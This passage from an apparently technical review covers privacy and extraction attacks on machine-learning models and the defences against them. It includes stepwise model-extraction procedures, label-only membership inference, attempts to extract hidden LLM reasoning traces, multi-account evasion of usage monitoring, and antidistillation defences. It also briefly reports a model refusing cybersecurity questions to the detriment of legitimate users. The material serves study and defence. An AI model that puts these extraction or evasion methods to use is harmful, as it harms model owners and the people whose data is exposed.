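In one combination, the attacker uses property inference to estimate how common an attribute is in the training data, then selects a better-balanced set of examples for learning to recognise it. On one CIFAR-10 model, this raised the accuracy of attribute inference from 50% to 89.4%. In three of the nine cases, including this one, the original attack's scores match those of a classifier that always gives the same answer, which makes this gain less impressive than it looks. In the other six, the gain was between about 2 and 8 percentage points. The property inference step also relied on 1,000 reference models.

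Membership inference improved more when the attacker also measured each image's distance from the decision boundary. On the same CIFAR-10 model, black-box accuracy rose from 66.4% to 85.1%. In a harder test on pictures of places, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% rose from 0.1% to 49%, though that attacker had the weights and already held part of the training data. An attacker without the weights has to query the model repeatedly for each image to measure the distance, which makes the attack much easier to detect than membership inference usually is.

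### Using recovered data to improve a copy

Reconstructed training data can, in turn, help an attacker copy a model. Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *InverseNet* (2021), tested this against image classifiers that returned only labels:

1. Query the target with a varied selection of public images and train a first substitute.
2. Use the substitute to find public images that lie far from the decision boundary, and query the target on those.
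3. Train an inverter on the answers to produce a typical image of each class, then create many variations of it.
4. Query the target on these images and retrain the substitute.

With 10,000 queries, the copies agreed with the target on 93.2% of handwritten digits, 86.1% of traffic signs and 75.4% of CIFAR-10 images. The method also worked on a commercial Alibaba Cloud service that detects pornography, reaching 80.53% agreement after 5,000 queries. In the simulated tests, it beat three earlier extraction attacks that used the same number of queries.

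The reconstructed images contributed only a small part of this. When Gong and colleagues removed the final round of queries, agreement fell by about 2 percentage points, and increasing that round from 1,000 queries to 4,000 made almost no difference. The images were also class averages, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker could do with actual leaked records.

ML-Doctor tested extraction with real training records, and they didn't help. Against the simplest network on STL10, an attacker who held 70% of the target's training images made a copy that agreed with the target 52.5% of the time, compared with 66.3% for an attacker who had only similar images. The second attacker had more images, which may explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the target was so confident about its training images that its scores for them revealed little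 about how it separates classes.

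## Limiting and altering what the interface returns

A model's owner can make its answers less useful to attackers by returning less information with each one or by altering what is returned. The hospital can do this to some extent with its X-ray classifier, because a doctor needs a diagnosis and a rough idea of its certainty, not a 16-digit probability.

### Rounded scores and bare labels

Rounding is the mildest restriction. The secret model from the extraction examples had weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, and three confidence scores were enough to solve for them. Solving the same equations with rounded scores gives:

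| Scores rounded to | First weight | Second weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimals | 1.95 | −0.98 | 0.49 |
| One decimal | 1.79 | −0.81 | 0.41 |

Even the cruder copy would give the right label for most inputs. An attacker who wants the exact weights can search for an input at which the rounded score flips from 0.6 to 0.7. The true probability there is 0.65, which gives the attacker an exact equation, though finding it takes about a dozen queries instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues tested their attack on multi-class linear models with rounded scores. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, and with two decimals the attack still did far better than extraction from labels alone.

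Rounding has a similarly limited effect on membership inference. In the LiRA example, a model's confidence on an unusual X-ray would be about 73% if the X-ray was not in its training data and 95% if it was. That difference survives rounding to the nearest 5%. Rounding helps when the evidence lies in later digits, such as the difference between 99.9% and 99.99%. Shokri and co-authors found that returning only the top three classes hardly weakened their attack. Returning only a label weakened it more but did not stop it, because the model mislabelled new records more often than training records.

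Limiting or altering the interface's output hindered inversion more than extraction or membership inference. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart found that rounding a face recogniser's scores to the nearest 0.1 stopped the black-box version of their attack from producing any image. The attack makes tiny changes to an image and measures how the score changes, but these changes were too small to alter the rounded score. However, the later boundary-repulsion attack reconstructs faces from labels alone.

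A confidence score roughly measures how far an input lies from the decision boundary. An attacker who can choose inputs can estimate that distance from labels alone, by changing an input until its label flips, so all three attacks have label-only versions. Extraction attacks use the flips to map the boundary, membership tests compare the distances of different records, and inversion by boundary repulsion moves away from the flips towards the middle of a class.

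Withholding scores therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. Most attackers trying to extract a simple model could still make the extra queries. Withholding scores may matter more against membership inference. An attacker who sees scores may need only one ordinary-looking query per person, whereas one who sees only labels has to send many slightly altered copies of the same X-ray, which the hospital is more likely to notice.

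### Logits, explanations and embeddings

Carlini and colleagues' attack on the last layer of commercial language models shows that a restriction can fail because of another feature. OpenAI returned probabilities for only five tokens, but this didn't protect the logits because customers could also bias them. Even if OpenAI had returned no probabilities, an attacker could have worked out the logits, with more queries, by adjusting the bias until the model's chosen token changed. A developer who limits one output therefore has to check what the remaining options reveal. Attackers can still approximately recover hidden prompts from a service that returns only text and allows no bias.

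Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, cite work on image models in which student models distilled from only the top few logits tended to perform worse. They also warn against distorting logits in a fixed way, because a distiller who collects enough inputs and outputs can learn to reverse the distortion.

Switching off explanations makes extraction much harder, but it can't protect a patient whose report has already leaked or stop attackers from building their own explanations.

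Search depends on embeddings, so they can't be reduced to labels. The hospital's search tool can still keep them on the server and return only the matching notes to staff, but this doesn't protect the embeddings if someone steals the database.

### Summaries in place of reasoning traces

A language model has to return text, and that text is enough to train a student model by distillation. Developers have therefore concentrated on replacing the reasoning trace with a summary. The benefit depends on how much more the student learns from the full trace than from the summary.

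Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, describes the company's recent work against distillation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student model scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8% when trained on summarised traces. The full traces therefore added 8.6 percentage points. This comparison does not show how much the student learned from the summaries, and a model that scores 71.8% is still useful for coding.

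OpenAI ran a similar experiment with one of its Astra-class models as the teacher, described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026). It trained two copies of the same student on the teacher's programming and defensive security work, one on summaries and the other on full traces, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives their scores on two security tests, one of which, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws.

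| Test | Reasoning allowed, in tokens | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | About 520,000 | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | About 520,000 | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | About 16,000 | After | 18.0% | 13.6% |

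Full traces helped when the students could reason at length, but the student trained on summaries did better when they could reason only briefly. The students learned from defensive work and improved at attacking, so OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits the transfer of dangerous skills. The experiment used one student model and one training recipe, and OpenAI plans to test others.

Academic results are less favourable to summaries. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most tests stop too early, because a serious competitor would continue with reinforcement learning, and that tests should judge the final model. In their experiments, a weak model expanded the summaries into approximate traces. A student trained on these was worse than one trained on the real traces, but after reinforcement learning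 the two performed about equally. The result held for summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For Gemini Flash 3.6, they had no full traces for comparison.

OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, but the gap remained, growing from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench and shrinking from 11.8 to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro. OpenAI's light training may explain some of the difference from the academic results, and the fact that the academics expanded the summaries first may explain more. Javaheri and colleagues worked only on mathematics, with students of at most 3 billion parameters, so their finding may not carry over to long programming or security tasks. Their result does show that a test on raw summaries can overstate how well summaries protect against a distiller who processes them.

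### Attempts to extract protected reasoning

Summaries protect the full trace only if attackers can't get it by other means. Attackers got it in the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in 2026, and the company has since measured how often such attempts succeed. Its test used six AI models as attackers, which saw only what an outside customer would see and changed tactics based on the target's replies. The table shows 日本時事新聞's figures for average success.

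| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, defences at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI had trained the newer model to refuse such requests and added classifiers that check inputs and outputs, including the values the model passes to external tools. The interface also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. Because the model and the defences changed together, the figures can't show how much each measure contributed.

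An attacker will choose the easier target. At launch, that was the earlier request, and collecting 10,000 traces, to match the number of answers Zhang and colleagues bought for trace inversion, would have taken about 18,500 attacks. With the updated defences, the current request is easier, and collecting 10,000 traces would take about 1.1 million attacks, roughly sixty times as many. These estimates assume that each success yields one usable trace and that real attackers are no better than the six models. A new technique could change the rates, and trace inversion requires none of these attacks because it uses only answers and summaries.

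Anthropic has made similar changes. In its newer models, customers with API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation history, and older models can't read newer models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods, together with classifiers and account bans, have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

### Antidistillation sampling

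Instead of hiding a trace, a developer can return one that makes poor training material. Savani and colleagues proposed doing this in April 2025 by changing how the teacher chooses each token. The developer doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so a small model stands in for it as a proxy:

1. Measure the proxy's loss on problems whose solution the developer wants to protect, and calculate the gradient g, the direction in which changing its parameters θ increases that loss fastest.
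2. Make two copies of the proxy. One has parameters θ + εg, which make it slightly worse at the problems, and the other has θ − εg, which make it slightly better. The step ε is small.
3. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, calculate how much more likely each candidate is under the worse copy than under the better one.
4. Add this difference to the teacher's own preferences and draw the token from the result.

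In symbols, the last two steps are

Δ(token) = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ − εg)] / 2ε

new probability ∝ exp(log p_teacher(token) / τ + λ · Δ(token))

Here τ is the temperature, which controls how random the teacher's choices are, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher is choosing between three words that would all continue its sentence:

| Next word | Teacher's probability | λ · Δ | New probability |
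|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 60% | −0.5 | 38% |
| "then" | 30% | +0.5 | 52% |
| "hence" | 10% | 0 | 10% |

The developer wants to know how much one training step on each word would harm a student. Calculating this directly would mean training on each word in the vocabulary separately and measuring the loss each time. Using the two copies gives nearly the same answer with far less computation. For very small steps, the harm from training on a word is proportional to how fast that word's probability rises as the proxy gets worse, because both are the same product of two gradients.

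On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by the same point didn't harm the student. A stronger setting of the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy to about 70% and made the student less accurate than it was without distillation. Achieving that with temperature alone would have lowered the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Running the proxy, which was about half the teacher's size, roughly doubled the computation for each answer.

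Altering reasoning traces can make them harder to read as well as less accurate. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows traces that switch to another language in the middle of an English problem, or contain malformed fragments, and still end in the right answer. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman (2026) reports broken syntax and chains of repetition, and proposes removing influential sentences whose content appears elsewhere in the trace, so that the rest stays readable. Visible damage also weakens the defense in practice, because a distiller can see which traces to avoid.

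### Rewriting the trace

Trace rewriting, which Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, leaves the teacher's choice of tokens alone. The teacher writes its trace as usual, and a second language model rewrites it before the customer sees it, keeping the answer and the general sense but making the reasoning less useful for training. The developer can improve the rewriting instruction automatically:

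1. An optimiser model proposes several instructions.
2. The second model uses each instruction to rewrite a set of traces.
3. Proxy students train on the original traces and on each rewritten set.
4. Each instruction gets a score, and the optimiser uses the scores to propose better ones.

score = average over proxies of (accuracy after original traces − accuracy after rewritten traces)

The best version reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or rose. Stronger students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the corrupted reasoning more thoroughly. Rewriting can also plant a watermark, which is an association between a chosen trigger and response. The developer can later test a suspect model for the watermark, which may provide evidence of copying but doesn't weaken the student.

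A distiller might try to clean up altered traces before training. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tests a related defence that corrupts the style of a trace, and finds that paraphrasing the traces with a model did not restore their value. But paraphrasing treats every trace alike, and a distiller can also choose what to learn from.

### Students that adapt

Most studies of these defences assume a student that gives every trace equal weight. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested a student that concentrates on the traces that help it most. It sent no extra queries and rewrote nothing. They also proposed a cheaper defence called Product of Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student:

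new probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1−γ) × (proxy's probability)^γ

The blend makes the teacher avoid tokens that it rates much more highly than the proxy does, on the theory that these carry the most new information. A larger γ gives the proxy more influence. On GSM8K, the results were:

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
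| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 5 points and the ordinary student's by 23. The adaptive student lost only about 5, as much as the teacher, which makes the defence a poor choice for a developer whose paying customers use the weakened teacher. On MATH, a harder set of problems, either defence cut the ordinary student's score from 15% to 9%, and adapting brought it back to 13%. These figures are a lower bound on what a distiller could recover, since a real one could also choose better prompts or collect more data.

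Reinforcement learning undoes much of the remaining damage to the student. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the two weaker settings almost matched a student trained on unaltered traces. They also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered traces were still worth collecting. The strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but only by making the teacher too inaccurate to sell.

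Both studies used small models and mathematics problems, and neither shows that every defence fails against every student. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that whether a defence counts as broken depends on how many queries and how much data the attacker has, and on what the interface returns. A defence that only increases the amount of data a student needs could still help if accounts have strict limits. But developers shouldn't rely on results from tests in which the attacker made no attempt to adapt to the defence.

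Javaheri and colleagues think the underlying difficulty is that a helpful answer contains the information a student model needs. A mathematician and a distiller who ask for the same proof both need all its steps. Withholding a whole subject avoids this problem, because the student can't learn from answers it never receives. For example, Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions reportedly defeated one rival's attempt to distil its skills in that area. The refusals also denied help to security staff with legitimate questions.

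### What users lose

Rounding a score removes almost nothing a doctor needs, but returning only a label hides whether the model gave "pneumonia" a score of 51% or 99%, and the first calls for a second opinion more urgently. Explanations might show that the classifier is relying on a mark left by the scanner instead of on the lungs. A hospital that removes explanations for everyone loses a way to catch its model's errors, which may be a bigger risk to patients than extraction.

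When language model providers limit what the interface returns, customers mainly lose the ability to check the model's reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them when a model acts on their behalf. He accepts that a trace isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, perhaps before it does something destructive. The provider can still read the trace, but may not know what the customer wanted the agent to do.

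An altered trace can be worse than a hidden one, because a reader may trust it. A summary carries less of this risk because it isn't presented as the full reasoning. Allouah and colleagues had a language model judge whether the steps in each trace were identifiable, relevant and checkable. Product of Experts produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling, and rewriting could reduce quality significantly. Ma and colleagues say their rewritten traces stay coherent, but coherent text can still omit or distort the step a user needs to check.

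Summaries can also protect privacy. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that summaries stop models from revealing memorised passwords and access keys that appear in the full trace. The hospital's assistant might likewise repeat details from a patient's letter in its reasoning but not in its answer, which is a reason to hide those traces even if nobody wants to distil the model.

Protecting the trace also creates work for software developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with summaries or trimming the results of earlier tool calls. With OpenAI's new models, such edits discard the reasoning that follows them, so the model has to reason again, which adds cost and delay and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to the history without editing it, or using its own compression feature, which preserves the later reasoning. Anthropic also required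 some developers to change their software. Anthropic says its classifiers have a false alarm rate below 0.1%, but according to 许 it charges for blocked requests, so legitimate customers pay for requests blocked by mistake.

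## Account controls and monitoring of queries

Limits on the interface affect all customers, most of whom are honest. An operator can also try to single out attackers by controlling who gets an account and monitoring how each account is used.

### What the operator controls and records

An identity check ties an account to a real person or company. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters used most. In early November, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share one device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). 日本時事新聞 reports that since 20 November, OpenAI has also required anyone who resells direct access to its models to get approval first. A company that only builds a model into its own app is exempt. Regional rules exclude customers by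 location or ownership. For example, Anthropic's ban on selling access to Claude in China also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Some rules depend on an account's age. Anthropic at first stopped only new API accounts from editing the conversation around Claude's reasoning, but a rule limited to new accounts would make older ones more valuable to resellers. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the rule now covers all API accounts on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

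Rate limits cap how many queries an account can send in a given time. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 108,200 queries to closely copy a small neural network. At 1,000 queries a day, that would take one account 108 days, but a hundred accounts could do it in just over a day. A rate limit's strength therefore depends on the checks that stop one attacker from opening many accounts. Even with those checks, a limit of 1,000 queries a day would not protect a linear model that an attacker can copy with 41 queries.

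The operator also collects records that can reveal an attack:

| Record | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| Registration | Many accounts opened in the same way within a few days |
| Payment | One card paying for accounts that claim to be unrelated |
| Network and device | Connections from addresses that a known reseller uses |
| Usage | A new account that runs at its maximum from the start, or a personal subscription with a whole company's traffic |
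| Content | Thousands of variations on one prompt |

### From single requests to networks of accounts

Early detectors looked for statistical oddities in one customer's queries. Juuti and co-authors designed PRADA, published in 2019, for services such as image classifiers:

1. For each new image from an account, find the most similar earlier image from that account with the same label, and record the distance between them.
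2. Compare the recorded distances with a bell curve, which they roughly follow when a customer sends ordinary images.
3. Raise an alarm if the fit is poor.

PRADA checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a bell curve. When it was designed, many extraction attacks created new queries by altering earlier ones. An attacker who changes 1,000 images by the same small step produces 1,000 nearly identical distances, which form a spike instead. PRADA detected every extraction attack its designers tried, with no false alarms. But an attacker can evade it by using natural photographs or by adding irrelevant queries until the distances look normal. Because PRADA examines each account separately, an attacker can also divide the work among several accounts.

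Providers of commercial language models now check single requests, whole accounts and groups of accounts. For single requests, Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to find attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes this kind of design for blocking harmful answers. A fast classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check. If the first classifier flagged 5% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed one in 50 of those, the overall false positive rate would be 0.1%.

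Even a rate of 0.1%, the upper limit Anthropic gives for its distillation classifier, would block 100,000 out of 100 million legitimate requests. As with membership tests, the reliability of an alarm also depends on how common the attacks are. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of extraction attempts:

| Attempts among 100 million legitimate requests | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
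|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 900,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% |

Many distillation requests don't ask for hidden reasoning, and each looks ordinary on its own. The operator can learn more by examining an account's requests together. Anthropic looks for a very high volume of requests concentrated on a few skills, repetitive structure, and content that would be especially useful for training a model.

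Distillers try to avoid this check by using many accounts. In the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests over two days in July, according to 日本時事新聞. That is an average of about four requests each, far too few to trigger any reasonable limit. Investigators therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, network addresses or prompt templates. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, apparently to spread the load and avoid detection. Once investigators link accounts, they can judge the combined traffic as if it came from one customer.

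Relying on these links can mean missing an attack or suspecting legitimate users. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to find. A hospital's staff may share an internet connection, an invoice and a set of standard prompts, and so look like a coordinated network. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators review suspicious activity and, where the evidence allows, identify who is behind it. Such an investigation takes much more work than counting queries.

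### Bans, charges and reported success

许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after their attacks began. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false positive rate below 0.1%, so attackers pay for these attempts even though they fail.

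Anthropic says it has given up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. A provider can be better off financially in the short term by doing nothing, because distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive.

OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, after a sharp increase in the summer of 2026. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes the company removing whole networks of accounts at once, so that distillers get less data, more slowly and at a higher cost. OpenAI has published no false positive rate for its safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate customers they affect.

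All these success figures are the companies' own estimates and cover only the attackers they can detect. In Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic's estimate that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data refers specifically to "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". The harvest of ordinary answers, which can also train a student model, may not have fallen as much.

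Undetected accounts could make the estimate too high. Suppose distillers used to take 100 million reasoning tokens a day through accounts that Anthropic had identified, and now take 5 million through such accounts and 20 million through others that it hasn't found. Anthropic would measure a fall of 95%, but the real fall would be 75%.

The number of bans is an even weaker measure of success, because resellers replace banned accounts. In February, when Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, it was already using classifiers and tools for finding coordinated accounts. The counts in its September report add up to about 190 million. Better detection and a longer list of companies may explain much of the increase, but the earlier defences didn't end the campaigns. The newer measures Anthropic described in October may work better.

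### Sharing information and altering answers

A distiller can respond to a ban by moving to another provider. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies use systems that switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. They recommend three actions:

- **Detection:** Look for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, including the usage patterns in the table of warning signs.
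- **Targeted changes to answers:** Subtly alter what suspected distillers receive, so that it is less useful to them.
- **Shared intelligence:** Compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models.

Sharing information helps because each company sees only part of a campaign, and a cloud platform may notice traffic that the model's developer has missed. In late 2024, Microsoft's security team spotted accounts, possibly linked to DeepSeek, that were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. Both companies then blocked the accounts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. OpenAI and Anthropic now share technical clues with other AI companies. OpenAI also advises developers to agree with their partners on when to act against an account, and to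 retest old attacks whenever they update their defences.

Altering answers is the most questionable of the three recommendations. As with altered reasoning traces, a legitimate customer flagged by mistake may trust the altered answers, which could be dangerous if the customer is a hospital. The benefit is also uncertain because, according to the advisory itself, distillers test the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

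### Attacks with little or no traffic

Monitoring is well suited to detecting extraction because an attacker must send many queries to copy a large model well. Membership inference from scores may take so few queries that someone testing 50 patients over a month would not stand out. Label-only membership inference is easier to detect because the attacker submits altered copies of each X-ray, which a detector that measures the distance between queries could find.

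An attacker may also need only a few attempts to extract a strongly memorised passage from a language model. The hospital could scan its assistant's answers for text from the fine-tuning letters and block any match. This wouldn't depend on how many queries the attacker sends, but it would miss paraphrases.

Once an attacker has downloaded a model's weights, the owner can't see the attacker's queries. Similarly, the hospital's database logs may reveal that embeddings were stolen, but they won't show the thief reconstructing the notes, because that happens on the thief's own computer. Some inversion methods also query the embedding model, but only the company running it would see those queries, and they would look like a customer preparing documents for search.

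### Showing that a model was copied

An owner who fails to stop extraction can still look for evidence of it in a suspect model. One kind of evidence is a watermark, which the owner can plant through trace rewriting or other methods. Another is a fingerprint, which is distinctive behaviour the original model already has, such as its particular mistakes.

An owner can watermark a classifier by training it to give strange answers to a few secret inputs. Suppose there are 20 such inputs, and a suspect model with ten classes gives the planted answer to at least ten of them. An unrelated model with an independent 10% chance of matching each answer would do this about seven times in a million. Missed copies are a bigger problem than false matches, because an attacker who never queries the secret inputs may train a substitute that hasn't learned the planted answers.

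In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2021), Jia and co-authors trained models to process watermarked and ordinary inputs in similar ways, so that a copy would tend to acquire the watermark too. They could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries to the copy, and the original lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average. But at a 95% threshold, an owner could mistake one in 20 unrelated models for copies, which is too many for an owner who tests every competing product.

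Dataset inference, a fingerprinting method that Maini and co-authors introduced in 2021, measures how far training records lie from the decision boundary, as label-only membership tests do. A copied model may inherit these distances from the original, so the owner tests the suspect model on records that only the original should have learned from. Maini and co-authors reported more than 99% confidence using 50 training records. Szyller and co-authors later showed that the method could wrongly identify an independent model as a copy if it was trained on different records from the same population, which would be a serious problem for two hospitals with similar patients.

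An owner can watermark text by slightly changing how the language model chooses words. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half, and the model favours one half. A student model trained on enough of this text learns some of the same preference. If the suspect model writes n tokens and g of them come from the favoured halves, the test is

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

An unrelated model should produce about 5,000 favoured tokens out of 10,000. If the suspect produces 5,250, z is 5, and a score that high would occur by chance about three times in 10 million if the choices were independent. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and co-authors detected training on watermarked text when it made up only 5% of the training data, with a false-positive chance below one in 100,000. But Pan and co-authors showed in 2025 that a distiller who works out the watermark's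 rule can remove its traces by rewriting the training text or correcting the student's word choices.

A positive watermark test also doesn't show how the developer got the text. A customer might have published watermarked answers online, and the developer might have collected them there without querying the original model. The owner would still need account records to prove an organised campaign.

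### Logs, privacy and legitimate users

An operator may have to compare months of requests to detect a slow attack, but the longer it keeps those requests, the more private information a thief, an employee or a court could obtain. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. If the hospital logged every question to its chat assistant, the log would be another store of patient information needing the same protection as the notes.

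The hospital could keep only the time, account and size of each request, which would be enough to enforce rate limits and find some suspicious patterns. It couldn't then check whether different accounts were sending variations on the same prompt. Storing embeddings instead of text would allow that comparison, but an attacker could reconstruct many of the shorter prompts from them. Even records without content could identify legitimate customers, just as Anthropic used request metadata to identify particular DeepSeek researchers.

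If one company wrongly flags a payment card or network address and shares that record with others, the owner could lose access to several services. In November 2026, many users complained that OpenAI had suddenly banned them, 机器之心 reports. Most seemed to have shared accounts or resold access, but some said they had only used the service themselves. OpenAI had not confirmed the wave of bans at the time, so it is unclear how many were mistakes. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. People who work through a chat service can lose their prompts and the history of unfinished projects when they are banned.

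Safety and privacy researchers are especially likely to trigger monitoring alerts because they may send thousands of nearly identical prompts to measure memorisation, and they deliberately try to break safeguards to test them. Students and independent researchers may also have no company documents to show in an identity check. A provider could approve such work in advance, but it would then be deciding who may investigate its own models.

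## Differential privacy and other protections in training

Monitoring does little against an attacker who sends one ordinary query or has already downloaded the model. To stop such attackers, the developer has to train the model so that it retains only limited information about each record. Differential privacy is the standard way to guarantee such a limit mathematically.

The definition compares two training runs. One uses a dataset D, and the other uses D′, which is the same except that one record is missing. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. According to Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, a training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

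Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely including one record can make any outcome. The outcome can become at most about 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, about 7 times as likely at ε = 2, and about 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for this limit to fail, preferably less than one divided by the number of records.

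Because the guarantee covers the model itself, it holds no matter how many queries an attacker sends or what they already know, even if they have the weights.

### DP-SGD

In ordinary training, each record produces a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error on that record. An unusual X-ray can produce a very large gradient and pull the model strongly towards itself. DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for differentially private training, limits that pull and hides what remains of it under noise:

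1. Pick a random batch of records.
2. Calculate each record's gradient g separately and clip it, which means shrinking it to a maximum length C if it is longer.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
4. Use the result to update the parameters.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

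clipped gradient = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

If the clipping threshold C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size, so it obscures less of the useful signal when the batch is larger.

The last step needs careful mathematics, because a loose calculation overstates the privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues give the example of 10,000 training steps that each use 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. For the same training and noise, the best earlier method gave a total of ε ≈ 9.34, while their improved proof gave ε ≈ 1.26.

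### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership tests. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker's test would answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the chance of getting a model in S is the test's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the chance is the false positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

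TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) states this as a limit on any test whatsoever. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε · (1 − FPR − δ)

The table uses whichever limit is stricter at a false positive rate of 0.1% and assumes δ is small enough to ignore. The last column also assumes that 1% of the people tested are members.

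| ε | Highest possible TPR | Highest possible reliability of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 91% |

Under pure ε-differential privacy, a membership inference attack's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and ε = 2, an attacker can therefore identify fewer than one member in a hundred. At ε = 8, the same formula gives 298%, which is no restriction, and the other limit that differential privacy sets on the true positive rate allows a nearly perfect attack. Even ε = 2 is much less restrictive if the attacker can tolerate more false positives. At a false positive rate of 10%, it allows a true positive rate of up to 74%.

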